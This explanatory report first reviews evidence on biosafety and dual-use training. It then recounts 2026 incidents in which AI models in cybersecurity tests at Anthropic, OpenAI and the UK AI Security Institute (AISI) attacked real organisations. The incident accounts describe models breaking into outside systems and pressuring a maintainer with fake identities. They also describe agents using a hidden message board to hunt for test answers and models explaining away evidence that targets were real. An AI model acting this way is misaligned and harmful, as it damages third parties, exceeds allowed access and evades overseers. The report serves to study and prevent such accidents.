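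The review cannot show that training fails, because Aldhamy excluded studies that tested an intervention and many of the staff surveyed had never had much training. In another of the Pakistani studies, 84.2% had no formal biosafety training. The findings on knowledge came partly from different studies, in different countries, than the findings on practice. Three studies that looked for a link between knowledge and practice found that staff who knew more followed the precautions better. Practice also varied widely, and several studies rated it as good.

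Training cannot remove some causes of the gap. Staff in Mongolian hospitals had hand hygiene training once or twice a year but often lacked hot water, sinks and soap. Russian laboratory workers avoided respirators because they were uncomfortable in hot weather and got in the way of the microscope. In the Brazilian hospital, the share of cleaners who said they always wore long rubber gloves around blood and body fluids fell from 49.1% to zero after the workshop because the hospital had none.

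The strongest evidence that training changes behaviour comes from randomised trials, most of them in other kinds of workplace. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) found 22 trials published between 1996 and 2007. Across six trials of acceptable quality, the median effect on behaviour was 1.09 standard deviations, which would put the average trained worker ahead of about 86% of untrained ones. Almost half of the estimates came from one Swedish study of office workers, but counting each study once gives a similar median.

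One of the six trials taught 60 nurses at a US hospital to treat all blood and body fluids as infectious. The nurses worked through realistic problems on a computer and received feedback on their answers. Two months later, the effect size for their behaviour was 1.25. In the review, 23 of the 34 courses lasted a single session, so a short course can evidently change how people work for at least a few months.

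### Whether fewer people are exposed

Robson and colleagues also looked for effects on health and found a median effect of −0.04, which is practically zero. They judged the evidence insufficient, which does not mean that training has no effect. The five trials behind the figure measured aches among office workers, skin problems, farm injuries and cuts from box cutters in supermarkets, but not infections or needlestick injuries. The Institute for Work & Health's *Training promotes safer practices* (2012) concludes that employers should provide training as part of a larger safety programme, because training alone will not necessarily prevent injuries.

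Needlestick injuries are a better test because they can expose people to pathogens and happen often enough to count. *Prevention of Needle-Stick Injuries in Healthcare Facilities* (Tarigan, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 17 studies of training alone, safer devices alone (such as needles with a built-in guard, or special disposal containers), or both together. The table counts two of the studies twice because they tested more than one approach.

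| Approach | Studies | Injury rate afterwards, as a share of the earlier rate | 95% confidence interval | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 6 | 66% | 50–89% | 41–85% |
| Safer devices alone | 5 | 51% | 40–64% | 26–64% |
| Both | 8 | 38% | 28–50% | 12–54% |

A hospital with 100 needlestick injuries a year could therefore expect about 66 after training, 51 after switching to safer devices and 38 after doing both. If training and devices worked independently, the combined figure would be about 34 (66% of 51), which is close to what the studies found. Training seems to cut the injuries that remain after the switch to safer devices by roughly a quarter. That estimate is uncertain because it comes mostly from comparing different hospitals and the confidence intervals overlap.

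Only one of the 17 studies was a randomised trial. Most of the others compared injury rates before and after a change, which can mislead in either direction. A hospital may start a training programme after an unusually bad year, and the rate would probably have fallen the next year anyway. But trainers usually urge staff to report injuries, so the recorded number can rise while the true number falls.

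The results for training also varied far more than those for devices. Tarigan and colleagues estimate that 90% of the variation between the training studies reflected real differences rather than chance, compared with 53% for devices. They suggest that differences in the courses' content, length and participants may explain this. Some courses were just presentations on standard precautions, while others also covered the risk and consequences of infection. Training courses differ much more between hospitals than safer needles do, so the average reduction of 34% is a poor guide to what any particular course will achieve.

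A later, more cautious review, *Education and training for preventing sharps injuries and splash exposures* (Cheetham, Ngo and colleagues, 2021), concluded that training may cause small decreases in sharps injuries 2 to 12 months afterwards. It rated the evidence as low to very low in quality. One reason the evidence is weak is that researchers have often studied other ways of preventing injuries. *Reducing Needle Stick Injuries in Healthcare Occupations* (Yang and Mullan, 2011) reviewed 14 controlled studies from the previous decade. Nine were about wearing two pairs of gloves, and only one tested a training programme.

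Surveys give a larger estimate of the benefit, but they are less reliable. A meta-analysis from Ethiopia, *Prevalence and associated factors of needlestick and sharp object injuries*, found that health workers who had not received training had 2.4 times the odds of injury of those who had. Hospitals that train their staff may also buy better equipment and employ more people, so training probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

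A large Chinese hospital achieved one of the biggest reductions in exposures, but it is hard to tell how much of the reduction was due to training. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Occupational exposure to blood-borne pathogens among health workers at a tertiary hospital*, surveyed 781 staff in 2016 and 1,559 in 2022. The proportion exposed to blood or body fluids in the previous year fell from 14.98% to 4.94%. Over that period, the hospital trained more of its staff, but it also introduced safer needles, upgraded its protective equipment, set up a safety management system and moved incident reporting online. The study had no comparison hospital. The COVID-19 pandemic also changed how everyone worked, although the rate had already fallen to 11.60% by 2017.

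Training was probably not the main cause of the two-thirds fall in exposures. In 2016, 85.28% of staff had already had training on blood-borne exposures, and by 2022 the figure had risen only to 92.68%. Staff also hardly improved on some of what the courses should have taught. The proportion who could correctly describe what to do after an exposure rose from 3.84% to 5.45%, and the proportion who knew the hierarchy of controls rose from 5.12% to 5.58%. Staff may still have learned safer habits that the questionnaire did not cover.

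The Chinese survey also shows how much changes in reporting can distort the results. Staff reported 29% of incidents to the hospital in 2016 and 64% in 2022. As a result, reported incidents per person fell by only about 15%, although actual incidents per person fell by about 62%. Many of the needlestick studies relied on such reports, so some of them may have underestimated how much training reduced injuries.

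### Why laboratory infections fell in the twentieth century

The longer history of laboratory infections also makes it hard to tell how much credit training deserves. Khan, Jawaid and Munir, in *Unlocking the Hidden Contagions*, trace recorded laboratory infections back to a case of typhoid in 1885. A 1915 survey identified 50 typhoid infections over the previous 30 years, six of them fatal. One major cause was mouth pipetting, in which workers drew up liquid by sucking on a glass tube and sometimes swallowed some of the culture.

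Khan and colleagues write that the risk has fallen steadily since 1965, and credit containment facilities, biological safety cabinets and greater awareness of the hazards. They link a sharp decline in fatal bacterial infections to the introduction of Class II cabinets in the 1960s. They list ending mouth pipetting among the most effective preventive measures, along with gloves, eye protection, disinfection and annual training that tests competence.

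The timing makes it plausible that cabinets reduced infections, but it doesn't establish how much each measure contributed, because several improvements arrived in the same decades. Old surveys also counted infections without reliably recording how many people were at risk, and laboratories had reasons not to report infections, as some still do. To separate the effects, a historian would need comparable records, over the whole period, from laboratories that adopted cabinets and training at different times.

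Vaccines also lower infections without lowering exposures. A worker immune to hepatitis B can prick a finger with a contaminated needle and not catch the disease, so a fall in infections may not mean that people are working more carefully. Infections can also rise while exposures fall, if fewer workers are vaccinated. At the Chinese hospital, exposures fell, but so did the proportion of staff vaccinated against hepatitis B, from 80.15% to 71.71%.

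The end of mouth pipetting is the hardest change to classify because it required mechanical pipettes, a rule against pipetting by mouth, and staff who understood the danger well enough to give up a familiar habit. Under the hierarchy of controls, the device counts as a better barrier and the rule as an administrative control, but neither would have achieved much without the other. New staff who had only ever seen mechanical pipettes needed little persuasion to use them.

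A 1957 study of tuberculosis in laboratory workers, which Khan and colleagues cite, suggests that skill made some difference. Junior and student technicians had the highest rate of the disease, and chief technicians, who had more training and experience, had the lowest. The study doesn't prove that competence protected the chief technicians, because they may also have spent less time handling samples, and years of exposure could have left some of them immune.

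### How much credit training deserves

People who think training is overrated can point out that safer needles reduced injuries more, and more consistently, than courses did, as the hierarchy of controls would predict. Training also appeals to institutions that want to look as if they have dealt with a problem. It usually costs less than rebuilding a laboratory, and an institution can provide it without supplying the equipment it recommends, as the Brazilian hospital could with rubber gloves for its cleaners. It also produces attendance records and puts the responsibility on the workers.

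One argument for training is that most barriers need a competent user. A safety cabinet does little for someone who opens a dangerous culture on the bench beside it, as happened with *Brucella canis* in Canada. Some needle guards work only after the user activates them, and a gown can contaminate someone who removes it incorrectly. The hospital already supplied gowns before the Brazilian workshop, but only one of the 12 cleaners observed folded the dirty side inwards while removing the gown. After the workshop, ten did.

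Training can also lead to better barriers. If the African managers' answers are even roughly accurate, some of them set up safety committees or found money for safety after their training. An evaluation that compared training with equipment would miss this benefit because it would attribute the whole improvement to the new equipment.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether people need any training to work safely with how much an extra course helps those who have already had some. Hardly anyone believes that people could work safely with no training. The studies came closer to measuring the effect of an extra course, since most of the Brazilian cleaners and Chinese hospital staff had already taken courses. No responsible laboratory would send untrained people to work with Ebola virus just to measure the effect of training. Training can therefore be essential even if one more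 annual refresher achieves very little.

The needlestick results suggest installing the barrier first and then training people to use it. A team testing a hazardous AI model would therefore block the outside connection before holding a course about it.

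## Teaching scientists to foresee misuse of their own research

Researchers who follow every safety procedure can still help someone else cause harm if they release a result, tool or dataset without considering who might use it. In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and three co-authors admitted in a journal article that they had overlooked this possibility for years.

Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to look for medicines. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to tell a conference how people could misuse its kind of technology. While preparing the talk, the staff ran the experiment that Chan and colleagues describe, in which a drug discovery model proposed toxic molecules. The team made none of the molecules (Hendrix, 2022, *Researchers Warn AI for Drug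 Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*), so their toxicity was only a prediction.

The team's explanation of its oversight is the most useful part for trainers. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote, on a page their chief executive later reproduced in a talk (Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*). They associated security concerns with people who handle pathogens or toxic chemicals, whereas they worked on computers. Even their own projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them think again. They needed the habit of asking what else their model could do. More training in chemistry would not have helped, because they already knew a great deal about toxicity.

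Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, call this a dual-use information risk: the risk that sharing information makes it easier for others to cause harm, by accident or on purpose. They treat it as separate from biosafety and biosecurity risks. A biosafety trainer can show someone the correct way to remove a glove and then watch them do it, but nobody can demonstrate the correct way to foresee how a stranger will use a dataset in five years. Two careful people may also disagree about whether to publish it. Teaching about dual use therefore has to develop foresight and judgement about disclosure.

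Training also has to reach researchers early. Greene and colleagues asked life scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how burdensome it would be to address information risks at different stages of a project. The average rating rose from 2.39 for project design to 2.64 for data collection and 3.29 for writing and publication. By the last stage, a team has a finished result and strong reasons to publish it. Ekins now recommends that researchers weigh benefits and risks before starting a project, and consider whether to do it at all.

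### What has changed since 2022

Scientists now acknowledge the problem more openly. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 200 protein-design scientists have publicly accepted that people could misuse AI-enabled design and have agreed to measures to reduce the risk. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference endorsed controls on data that could help AI systems contribute to biological weapons.

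Practice has changed less. Hanke and colleagues found no binding rules that require developers of biological AI models to reduce misuse risks. A 2024 US policy recommended that institutions voluntarily review computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace that policy, but no new version had appeared when Hanke and colleagues wrote. They also cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models, in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. An earlier study cited by Bengio and colleagues found safeguards in 3% of 375 tools, but the samples differ, so the two figures don't show a decline. A missing safeguard also doesn't prove that a developer never considered misuse, because most of these models pose no substantial risk and some developers may have correctly decided that they needed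 no safeguards.

Hanke and colleagues argue that developers of biological models can usually foresee the hazard before they start. A general-purpose chatbot may gain a dangerous ability that nobody intended, but a team that builds a model to predict how viruses escape immunity knows from the start what it hopes to achieve. They propose a review before development whenever a team will train a model on sensitive pathogen data or can reasonably expect the model to have a capability of concern, such as predicting changes that would make a pathogen spread more easily.

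The second question is easier for someone with little background in security. Bloomfield and colleagues have drafted five levels for biological data. The lowest covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. A developer could look up a dataset's level instead of predicting what a model will do with it. The levels are still preliminary and would need revising if models learned dangerous abilities from data that looks harmless. The first question will always involve judgement. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that even experts apply terms such as "reasonably anticipated" differently, so they want training materials for reviewers, standard criteria with examples, and at least two independent reviewers for each case.

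### Courses for life scientists

Biologists have taught this subject since the mid-2000s. Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford and Brian Rappert of the University of Exeter ran seminars for practising researchers. They wrote on the University of Exeter's *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual Use Research* page that they wanted to inform scientists about the dual-use debate and get them discussing the merits of proposed policies. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, counts 90 early seminars in 13 countries, and the total later passed 100. Experts at Bradford then developed the first online biosecurity course.

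The seminars also helped organizers learn what scientists thought, which often differed from the views of specialists working to strengthen the ban on biological weapons. Greene and colleagues, citing this and later research, write that many life scientists are unaware of dual-use issues, interpret them narrowly or resist seeing their own work as dual-use. A lecture may not persuade someone who thinks the risk applies to other people, but in a discussion the speaker can at least hear that objection and answer it.

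The seminars' effect is harder to judge, because the number of seminars and countries measures only their reach. Dual-use education reached only some life science students, technicians and faculty, according to the National Academies' *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011). Technicians mostly learn about responsible conduct through biosafety training, so a university that teaches dual use only in ethics seminars will probably miss them.

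At a workshop that informed the same publication, course developers said that real research cases and fictional scenarios engaged at least some groups of students. This is evidence about reaction, the first level of Kirkpatrick's scheme. The National Academies also noted that most of the examples came from the United States and other developed countries, and that teaching elsewhere would need material closer to local students' experience.

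Student teams in the iGEM competition learn to consider the consequences of research while designing and building their own synthetic biology projects. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans writes that iGEM trains 6,000 students a year to put the social context first in their designs. This format improves on a seminar because students consider the consequences of a project they care about, while they can still change the plan. But the 6,000 figure counts participants and doesn't measure the training's effect, and students who enter such a competition may already be more interested in these questions than most. A fair test would compare their later research decisions with those of similar students who did not take part.

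Changes in conduct are harder to detect after training in research ethics than after safety training, where an observer can watch how a nurse handles blood. When a scientist publishes a dataset, an observer cannot tell whether the scientist considered its risks first. Higher test scores are therefore even weaker evidence of changed conduct after an ethics course than after a biosafety course.

### Teaching about hazards without spreading them

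Some people worry that lessons about misuse will give students dangerous ideas. Urbina and his co-authors faced the same problem when they published. Spiez Laboratory approved their article before submission. They withheld some details, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. The process took five months, and the journal then accidentally released the article before telling them.

Ekins reports that the article led to contact with White House offices, a call from the FBI, dozens of news reports and podcasts, and approaches from companies with business ideas. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) titled their follow-up letter *A teachable moment for dual-use*, but Ekins still asks whether the article should have been published. Ovadya and Whittlestone would call this publicity an attention hazard. Nobody can tell whether the article alerted someone with bad intentions, and Ekins and his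 co-authors could not have warned their colleagues without revealing that such a use was possible.

Teachers can leave out more technical detail than authors can, because a course needs to teach people to ask who else could use a result, and that does not require a working example. An instructor can use a fictional project or an old case that is already public.

A carefully prepared introductory class also seems unlikely to give anyone looking for dangerous ideas much that isn't already public. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched 52,713 biology preprints (papers posted before peer review) for terms linked to hazardous research and found them in 2,361. A language model then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches and flagged 232. If the other matches were flagged at the same rate, about 1% of all the preprints would be flagged.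 That estimate is rough, because there was no large-scale human check of the flags and a second model scored the same 1,000 papers much lower, averaging 0.19 rather than 1.16 on a scale from 0 to 5. A flag also does not mean that anyone could use the paper to do harm.

Student projects intended to make the world safer may produce something hazardous. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, written for participants in its biosecurity course and hackathons, gives several examples. A benchmark that tests whether AI models can assist with dangerous biology could help a developer restrict those models, but it could also help a malicious person choose the best one. A detailed list of weaknesses in biosecurity could guide an attacker as well as a defender.

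BlueDot's most important advice to students is to find an experienced mentor. BlueDot also tells them to check their reasoning with others, consider whether the work belongs in an institution with stronger security, and, before creating anything, consider who would benefit if it became public. Students who are unsure whether a project is dual-use should ask someone.

Consulting others matters because if many people independently consider a risky project, only one of them has to go ahead for the damage to happen. BlueDot calls this the unilateralist's curse. If 25 teams each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to proceed, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. Training that cut each team's chance of error to 1% would still leave an overall chance of about 22%. An experienced mentor may know that other teams have rejected the same idea, and why. Hanke and colleagues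 suggest an anonymised register of review decisions, which would give developers some of the same information.

### What researchers think and what they do

In a survey by Greene and colleagues, most of the life scientists felt responsible for risks they had not been trained to handle. The survey covered 127 people at one US university in early 2022, all of whom manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Most questions about a particular risk went to 33 to 37 of them, chosen at random.

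| | Laboratory accidents | Deliberate misuse of materials | Release of harmful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had attended training mainly on this risk | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Felt at least slightly responsible, unofficially, for considering it | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Students, postdocs and staff who considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist should | 4 of 19 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 22 |

The bottom row gives reason not to expect too much from courses. Far more people had training on accidents than on information release, but about the same small share met their own standard for each. Training might still have led participants to think about accidents more often, since they also set a higher standard for accidents in some cases. The groups are also too small for a firm comparison. Most participants worked in relatively low-risk laboratories, so it may sometimes have been reasonable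 for them to think about these risks rarely.

AI researchers reported a similar gap between concern and action. Between April and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who work on language technology. It defined dual use as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. Of the 48 people who completed the survey, 77% thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse. Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks they believed were unlikely to cause harm, but did not explain how they judged this.

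Another 208 people started the survey without finishing it, and those who finished may have cared more about the subject than most. Language models have also become far more capable since then, and their risks are far better known. The survey is therefore a poor guide to awareness today, but it shows that researchers can consider a problem important and still do nothing about it.

*Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports a more recent survey in protein design. Up to 54 members of the community around Rosetta Commons, a consortium that develops software for designing biological molecules, responded. Most were at least moderately familiar with biosecurity and felt confident that they could evaluate the risks of their own work. When asked how they had done so, some described checking individual proteins, for example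 for toxicity, but none gave an example of assessing an AI model. Their confidence may therefore have been untested, though many of them probably used models rather than built them and so had less reason to assess one.

Curtis and colleagues knew of some developers who had assessed their models, including the teams behind the protein models AlphaFold 3 and ESM3. As far as they could tell, every such assessment began after the main training run, and no team had decided beforehand what result would require it to act. A developer who waits until after training has already spent money on the model and may find reasons to consider almost any result acceptable.

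Most respondents also doubted the reasons developers gave for restricting access to tools. Some in the community suspected companies of using safety as an excuse to protect commercial interests. Instructors who tell these researchers to share less will probably meet the same suspicion. They may do better to present cases in which openness and restriction both have real drawbacks, and let researchers argue for either.

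### Who is responsible

Evans objects that better training alone would not have solved the problem Urbina and his co-authors described. Whether anyone asks how an AI tool could cause harm depends on institutional culture, economics and politics as well as on individual scientists. In Evans's view, researchers have little incentive to raise such questions, and oversight focuses on known dangers, leaving little attention for fields where new ones are likely to appear. Training could then become a way for institutions to shift a problem they created onto individual scientists.

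The surveys support much of this argument. Only seven of the life scientists thought career pressures encouraged people to consider any of the risks, and most thought the pressures discouraged it. Among the language-technology researchers, only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support. Specialist help is also scarce, so a researcher who learns to recognise an information risk may find that nobody at the university knows what to do about it. In *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024) surveyed US biosafety and biosecurity professionals on how they divided their time between the two fields. Of the 295 who answered, 205 spent about three-quarters or more of it on biosafety, and only 17 spent as much on biosecurity.

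But institutions also depend on individuals to notice the problem, because a review board can't assess a model it doesn't know about. Under the process that Hanke and colleagues propose, an academic project's leader would tell the institution that the project needed review. Better teaching would not prevent a leader from staying silent to avoid extra costs or protect future funding, a possibility that Hanke and colleagues acknowledge.

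An institution can make speaking up easier by appointing a knowledgeable contact before it runs the course. Greene and colleagues say that training should tell scientists whom to call and make sure they feel safe doing so. They also recommend short checklists, such as the Dutch government's Dual-Use Quickscan, which would let most projects pass quickly and leave more time for the few that need attention. Funders could put similar questions on grant applications, since projects are easiest to change at that stage. Applicants would then have to consider misuse even if they had forgotten the course, although Hanke and colleagues warn that funders may lack the expertise to judge the answers.

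## How accidents happen in research on dual-use AI

Courses on dual use mostly teach researchers to think about what they release, but harm can also begin earlier, during an experiment that nobody meant to affect outsiders. In the summer of 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, each disclosed that a cybersecurity test had reached real computers or real people. All three had asked models to break into practice systems, and none of the staff intended harm. Their accounts are useful to trainers because they record what staff assumed, what they saw and when they acted.

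### An open connection that nobody checked

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model plays an attacker and has to retrieve a piece of secret text (the flag) from another machine. An outside company, Irregular, built the evaluation environments, which had internet access although Anthropic believed they did not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew about the open connection until Anthropic investigated in July.

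In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, models broke into the systems of three organisations. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Another published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. A third lost contact with its target, searched the internet for alternatives and broke into an unrelated company's application.

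The accident began with an assumption that the environment was closed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a follow-up from August, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. In the Kenyan laboratory, workers read a pressure gauge before they go in. The equivalent here would have been to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the first run. Two companies shared the work, so each could easily have assumed the other had done this.

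A quick check for internet access might not have been enough. Only the model in the name mix-up could connect directly from its own machine. The others got online indirectly, one of them through the machines it was supposed to attack. In those cases, a tester who checked only the model's own machine would probably have found no direct internet connection and started the run with more confidence.

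The prompt made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat any real system they came across as part of the exercise. It told every model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Whoever wrote the prompt at Anthropic presumably believed that the models had no internet access.

In July, Anthropic thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had made clear which systems were off limits. Later experiments make that less certain. Anthropic replayed parts of the software package incident with an added reminder to deal only with systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The original run had nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the start would soon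 have been many turns back. But the model in the replays was already pursuing a harmful plan, and a clear limit at the start might have kept it from forming one.

Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards, as testers often do, because the tests would have been impossible with them on. This left the closed environment as the only protection. When Anthropic later ran the filters from three newer models on the transcripts, all of them reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (fragments of text), because the instructions contained an explicit request for an attack.

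Nobody was watching the runs live, although there was plenty of time to step in. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The model that published the software package got online at around its 30th action and published the package at around its 1,400th. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones, and a random 10% would have had only a 47% chance.

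Anthropic therefore discovered the three incidents late. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an accident of its own. It found the first signs that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

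Anthropic had used AI agents to search the transcripts for this review because there were so many and time was short, and the search missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no other case as serious.

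Training could have helped most before the first run. A tester who had practised finding a hidden connection would know to check the target machines as well as the model's own. Training could have helped less with the late discovery, because even skilled people cannot read 141,006 transcripts.

### Operational failure or bad conduct by the models

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. On this reading, the models did what the exercise asked but had a false, though arguably reasonable, belief about where they were, and the remedy would be better checks by staff.

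By September, the company thought the models' own conduct was also at fault. Its longer assessment describes biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The software package incident is the strongest evidence for this second reading. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its actions during the run. In replays, stronger signs that the system was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but did not significantly change what the model did. It dropped its plan to publish the package only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public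 internet.

The model in the name mix-up behaved differently. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which it kept interacting with the company's system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was reading pages or data. A firmer note from the operator reduced the share to zero. For this model, at least, clear limits in the tester's prompt could have made a large difference.

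These experiments are limited because the replays started partway through a run, after the model had already gone wrong, and because Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. The two explanations are compatible. The open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, and the faults in their conduct help explain why they continued after reaching them. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed.

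The second reading limits what staff training can achieve. A tester can find an open connection but has no comparable way to tell that a model will explain away evidence, and Anthropic had not discovered how serious the problem was in its checks before release. Newer models do better but are still not reliable. In simulated versions of the exercise, the model from the software package incident took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two later models. Testers therefore have to plan as if the model will not avoid harmful actions on its own.

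Anthropic's first explanation was partly a human error. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their own statements. Investigators can learn to check a model's account of its reasons against other evidence. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

### When the internet access was deliberate

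AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests of seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks. Staff gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what a capable attacker could do with the models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions involving real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

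Everyone knew about the connection, so checking it would have changed nothing. AISI's mistake was that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Staff also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not previously been clear that models needed such an instruction. Training could have helped by teaching staff to repeat the risk assessment for each more capable model, much as US laboratories hold an extra refresher when a project introduces new pathogens.

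Anthropic had a milder accident after a similar choice. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that on 18 July one of Anthropic's models was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a police site about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a false tip that was marked as spam. Whoever set up the exercise could have used copies of webpages instead of live ones, a safer option near the top of the hierarchy of controls.

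AISI responded quickly once it had a warning. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Pathogen laboratories run emergency drills to achieve this kind of response. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

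### When staff saw warnings and testing continued

OpenAI's models ran in an environment that had no direct internet access but was connected to a shared service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently looking for the answers to their test.

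A tester could not have found an unknown flaw by checking settings, but someone might have questioned the design. The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, who considered the agents' access to such a service unnecessary. The same article cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident.

Staff also had several chances to act before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package service as a message board with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Responders traced a 27 June security alert to agents using the message board and moving through the network, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

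On 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July. On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although their responders had come across it in June.

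Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect its own tests with the break-in until 20 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The pattern is much easier to see afterwards. In June, an agent leaving notes in a package store may have looked like a curiosity, and on-call staff everywhere handle alerts that turn out to be harmless. Training could have taught OpenAI's staff to stop and find out why when a model communicates or connects in a way nobody intended, but it would have worked only if they also knew whom to tell and who could halt a test. OpenAI has since begun setting rules on what staff must escalate and who decides, which suggests that these were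 unclear before.

Automatic monitoring could have made up for some of the hesitation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had mainly monitored the models its staff used and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

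The account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a separate inquiry in which three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, but they set out to understand the models' behaviour rather than the staff's decisions. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to look for root causes after such incidents, which could take weeks or months. Canadian laboratories already have to report the root causes of every exposure, but they investigate the exposures themselves.

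### Tasks that could not be finished

All three organisations had given models tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. At AISI, errors in the prompt led agents in some runs to believe that they could not succeed without going beyond the intended limits. Fixing the prompts would not have been enough, because agents in other runs misbehaved even with the right instructions.

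Two of Anthropic's incidents began when the target became unavailable. In one, the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. In the January incident, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task because it could no longer succeed, but a mistake in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. The model tried to end the task seven more times, and in the meantime it broke into a third party's machine.

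A working way to end the task might have prevented some of this. Anthropic replayed the shutdown incident with new instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

This may be the easiest lesson from the incidents to teach, because checking for impossible tasks doesn't require special insight into AI. Before a test, someone could work through the task by the intended route, leave it running for as long as the model will have, and try the stop command. This rehearsal would have revealed a stop command that did nothing, though it would not prove that every task is solvable, especially if the tasks are too hard for the staff.

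### Mistakes in training models

Errors in training a model can cause accidents later, by making the model more likely to break rules or by hiding the signs that it has. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers read this reasoning to see what a model is trying to do, but usually avoid scoring it during training, because a model might learn to write reasoning that looks good and conceal the rest. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and traced the error to several wrong settings in code that had become messy over time.

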